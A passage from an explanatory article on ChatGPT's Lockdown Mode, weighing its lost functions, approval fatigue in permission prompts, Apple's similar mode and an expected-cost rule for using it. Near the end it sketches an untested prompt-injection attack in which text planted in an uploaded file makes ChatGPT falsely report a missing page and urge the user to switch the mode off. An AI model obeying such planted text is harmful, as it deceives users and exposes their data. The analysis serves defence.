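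The number of routes for data theft that OpenAI has missed is unknown. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the whole lockdown mode. Check Point's disclosure concerns one feature, and Peec checked only whether ChatGPT could still return the home pages of some well-known sites.

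## What does a lockdown cost its users, and who should use one?

Nobody has measured well how much Lockdown Mode inconveniences its users or how much it protects them. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published user study of the mode, no figure for how many people have turned it on and no documented pattern of complaints. This lack of evidence doesn't mean users are content, since anyone who finds the mode a nuisance can turn it off. The best guide to its drawbacks is OpenAI's own description of what stops working.

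### The cost by task

Users notice at once when a lockdown removes a function. But web search still works and may return old or incomplete results, which users may act on without noticing the problem.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* has the most detail on what a search of stored pages can miss. It covers company workspaces, some of which get this kind of search through Lockdown Mode. OpenAI may update some pages quickly but doesn't promise to update any particular page on a schedule. A page may be missing because it is new or rarely visited, requires a login, depends on scripts, or belongs to a site that blocks crawlers. Coverage also varies by language and region. ChatGPT will probably do well on questions about a large company's history but badly on questions about what a village council decided last week.

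| Task | What the mode removes | What may be out of date or missing | What the user can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following current news | Live pages | The latest reports | Paste in the article |
| Research across many sources | Deep research | Small or specialised sites, and links to pages OpenAI has not stored | Ask narrower questions and supply missing sources |
| Shopping | Shopping research and shopping agents | Prices and stock | Check the shop's own page before buying |
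| Analysing a file from the web | ChatGPT's ability to download it | Nothing, if the user fetches the current file | Download the file and upload it |
| Working in connected apps on a personal account | Live access and write actions that conflict with the mode's protections, and all of Finances | Anything that has changed since the user copied it | Paste in messages or upload exported files |

Users mostly lose time when a lockdown removes a function. If Maria wants ChatGPT to compare six suppliers' price lists, she can download and upload them herself in a few minutes. Replacing deep research takes longer, because she has to direct the search herself. A stale result can do more harm than a delay, because she may place an order based on last month's price if ChatGPT presents it as today's. Personal users see a label beside the message box reminding them that the mode is on, but OpenAI warns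 that a workspace with offline search may show no separate sign of it.

Losing connected apps is probably the largest drawback of a lockdown mode on a personal account, but those apps are also where the mode protects the most data. Someone who has connected no apps and only asks general questions gives up less by turning the mode on, but also has less data to steal.

### Administrators' work

Offline search also creates work for administrators of managed workspaces. OpenAI advises them to check beforehand whether it will apply to the whole workspace or only to certain roles, which other features and permissions will change, and which groups should have it. Administrators who can't find the setting have to ask OpenAI.

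Lockdown Mode also makes more work for administrators when an employee reports that an app has stopped working. OpenAI lists five possible causes, including a restriction in the Lockdown Mode role, an app that was never assigned to the employee, an action that was never enabled, and a lack of access to the file itself, which is unrelated to the mode. OpenAI tells administrators to review the role and the app settings together, since either can cause the problem.

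Setting up a role takes about the same work for five employees as for fifty, but a larger group will ask for more exceptions. Each exception restores a function that someone needs but may also reopen a route for data theft.

### One switch or many warnings

An assistant could instead leave every feature on and ask the user before each risky action. The user could then judge each request on its details. But people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls *approval fatigue*.

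According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. But users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

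The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Low stakes alone don't explain why refusals became rarer in longer sessions, though testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to justify making the classifier its default. Still, a warning that seven in eight people dismiss is weak protection, even if people with their own data at stake dismiss it considerably less often.

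Many people also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

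*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design, and few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Clearer wording can therefore help. But the paper adds that agents pose a problem of their own, because the request may not contain the information a user needs. Copilot Cowork's messages to the user's own inbox, for example, would have looked harmless in any approval window.

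Even professionals find such requests hard to judge. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, and were much less sure how agents used data out of view, which is where data theft largely happens. The researchers also warn that people may keep approving requests out of fatigue, so software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

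OpenAI shares this concern, and designed its link check to keep warnings rare so that people don't learn to click through them. In Lockdown Mode, users no longer face some of these decisions, such as whether to give code in Canvas network access.

But deciding in advance can work less well than judging each action as it comes up. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies the participants wrote beforehand stopped fewer overreaching actions than either asking the participants each time or having a model review each action. This result is a warning for administrators of managed workspaces, who have to choose many of the restrictions themselves.

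Anthropic's classifier is another way to reduce approval fatigue. It keeps the functions that a lockdown removes, but it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises the five commercial agents it examined because their only alternative to constant permission requests was often a language model that users could hardly control. A lockdown switch gives users more control, though it is rather crude.

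### Apple's precedent

Apple released its Lockdown Mode for iPhones in September 2022. It protects against *mercenary spyware*, expensive surveillance software such as Pegasus that companies sell to governments. Like OpenAI's mode, it is optional and meant for a few people at high risk, and it removes features that attackers could use. For example, it blocks most types of message attachment, as well as video calls from people the user has never called. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* explains that users can exempt a website they trust from its restrictions on web browsing.

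The evidence that Apple's Lockdown Mode works is encouraging but thin. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* reports that Apple had yet to see anyone hack a device with the mode on, and Apple repeated this in March 2026. The claim carries some weight because the mode's users probably include many people spies want to hack. But Apple can count only the attacks it discovers, and nobody has published how many attackers tried. Researchers have indicated that the mode can block and reveal one Pegasus attack. The FBI could not get into reporter Hannah Natanson's seized iPhone, which had the mode on, though other protections may have been responsible.

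These cases appear in the revised version of *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* by Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024), who believe it is the first academic study of the mode. Mader used the mode full time for three months in 2023 and kept a daily journal. He noticed few big changes and wrote early on that the mode "could as well not be active".

The mode did cause some problems. On a hike, a website's route map disappeared, so he had to leave the navigation to a friend. He couldn't open PDF or Word files in Apple's messaging app without turning the mode off for the whole phone. He got constant notifications about harmless things, such as that the phone would not share his screen-time data with his family group. He also suspected the mode when a ticket purchase failed for an unrelated reason. ChatGPT users may similarly wonder whether their lockdown mode is to blame when a page won't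 load.

Mader and colleagues acknowledge that one computer scientist's experience can't show how the mode feels to people under threat. A journalist who receives documents from strangers every day would run into the file restriction far more often.

There doesn't appear to be a figure for how many people use Apple's mode either. Mader and colleagues suspected that few did, and their interviews with democracy activists suggested that some of the people it could help had never heard of it. To turn it on, users have to find the setting at the bottom of a menu, confirm the choice, enter a passcode and restart the phone.

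Apple tells most people that they will never be targeted by such an attack, which is plausible because the spyware is so expensive. Planted text costs almost nothing to send, which is a reason for more people to use OpenAI's mode than Apple's. But Mader could forget that Apple's mode was on, whereas someone who relies on ChatGPT for live research or email will miss those functions every day.

### A rule for deciding

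In terms of expected cost, a user should turn the mode on when

p × r × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that, without the mode, an attacker would steal the user's data over some period, such as a year. The mode removes a share *r* of that risk. The loss from a theft is *L*, and *c* is the cost of the lost functions over the same period. The left side is the loss the user can expect to avoid.

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, *r* is 0.9 and *c* is $15, all invented values, the mode is worth using when the loss would exceed 15 / (0.00001 × 0.9), or about $1.7 million. A company negotiating a takeover might lose that much, but most people's chats contain nothing so valuable. This threshold changes greatly with the assumed values.

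| Chance of theft (*p*) | Share removed (*r*) | Cost of lost functions (*c*) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | $15 | About $1.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | $15 | About $17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.45 | $15 | About $3.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | $600 | About $67 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | $0.50 | About $56,000 |

The value of *p* is the hardest to estimate because it depends on both how often attackers target the user and how often their attacks work, and laboratory tests measure only the second. Reports of real thefts don't supply the missing figure. For example, The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had maliciously used the flaw in ChatGPT's code sandbox, but victims would have noticed nothing. The value of *p* also varies between people. An executive whose address is on the company website will receive more hostile mail than someone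 who uploads only their own notes.

Estimating *r* requires knowing which routes attackers will use. If the mode closes nine of ten routes, it may stop nearly all thefts or hardly any, depending on whether attackers know about the tenth. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, *r* may have been close to zero against an attacker who knew about it. In a managed workspace, *r* also depends on which apps the administrators leave on.

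The rule also treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $20. Someone who would be ruined by losing $2 million may sensibly pay more than $20 to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance. *L* should also include harm to other people. If a journalist's chat reveals a source, for example, the source may lose a job or go to prison.

Users can at least estimate *c* for themselves, and it varies by task. When Maria uploads a contract and asks about its clauses, she needs no live pages or apps. She loses almost nothing by using the mode, so it is worth using even if a theft is very unlikely. When she asks for tomorrow's trains in a chat with nothing private in it, the mode may make the answer useless, and there is little for it to protect.

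### The dispute over defaults

OpenAI leaves the mode off by default and says most users don't need it. Willison takes the mode's existence as a sign that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect data from a determined attacker. In a post, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends the mode to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and considers the loss of functions worthwhile for them.

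Both positions can be right. Willison describes what a determined attacker could do, and attacks that got past earlier link checks support his inference. OpenAI's advice concerns whether most people would gain more than they lost. With the invented values above, they would not. But OpenAI has not published the estimate of *p* behind its advice, so users can't check whether it applies to them.

OpenAI has also broadened its description of the intended users. In February it named executives and security teams, and by June it was also recommending the mode for moments when users are willing to give up some functions for stricter protection. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* told readers that most of them didn't need the feature, but also quoted OpenAI's statement that it is for people who handle sensitive data. That includes anyone who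 uploads a medical report or a tax return, at least for that chat.

An optional setting protects only people who know they need it. Mader and colleagues cite a study of 50 Black Lives Matter activists, only five of whom were worried about hacking and weaknesses in their devices. Apple partly makes up for this by alerting people it believes spyware has targeted. Citizen Lab reports that those who receive an alert are advised to turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's help page for its own Lockdown Mode describes no comparable alert.

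Turning the mode on for everyone would protect people who have never heard of prompt injection, but it would also take live search and connected apps away from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom may never be targeted. Many would turn it off for good, as Claude Code users have done with permission requests. A default that depends on the content of the chat seems more promising. David C's rule that a model should lose privileges when it reads a stranger's text would work this way. ChatGPT could restrict outside access as soon as a user uploads a file. That would inconvenience people whose files contain nothing private, but it would not require users to assess their own risk.

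### Turning the mode off for one chat

As a compromise, OpenAI currently lets personal users turn the mode off for a single chat. This avoids a problem with Apple's mode. Mader doubted that someone who had to turn off protection for a whole phone to open a file would always turn it back on. ChatGPT users don't have to remember to do so, because the account setting stays on and still protects their other chats.

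The danger is that people will turn the mode off when it gets in their way, which will often be when ChatGPT is trying to contact an outside system. By then the chat may already contain private data and planted text. Turning the mode off also reopens every route it had closed in that chat, whereas approving a link after a warning allows only one address.

An attacker might even encourage the user to turn the lockdown mode off. ChatGPT can legitimately report that it has no stored copy of a page. An attacker could plant text in an uploaded file to try to make ChatGPT give the same report falsely and suggest turning the mode off, and the user could not easily tell the difference. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

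Users are safer if they decide whether to use lockdown before a chat begins and keep private files out of unlocked chats. OpenAI describes no per-chat switch for managed workspaces, so an employee has to ask an owner for a change of role. This is slower, but it makes it harder for an attacker to use planted text to persuade the employee to drop the protection halfway through a task.
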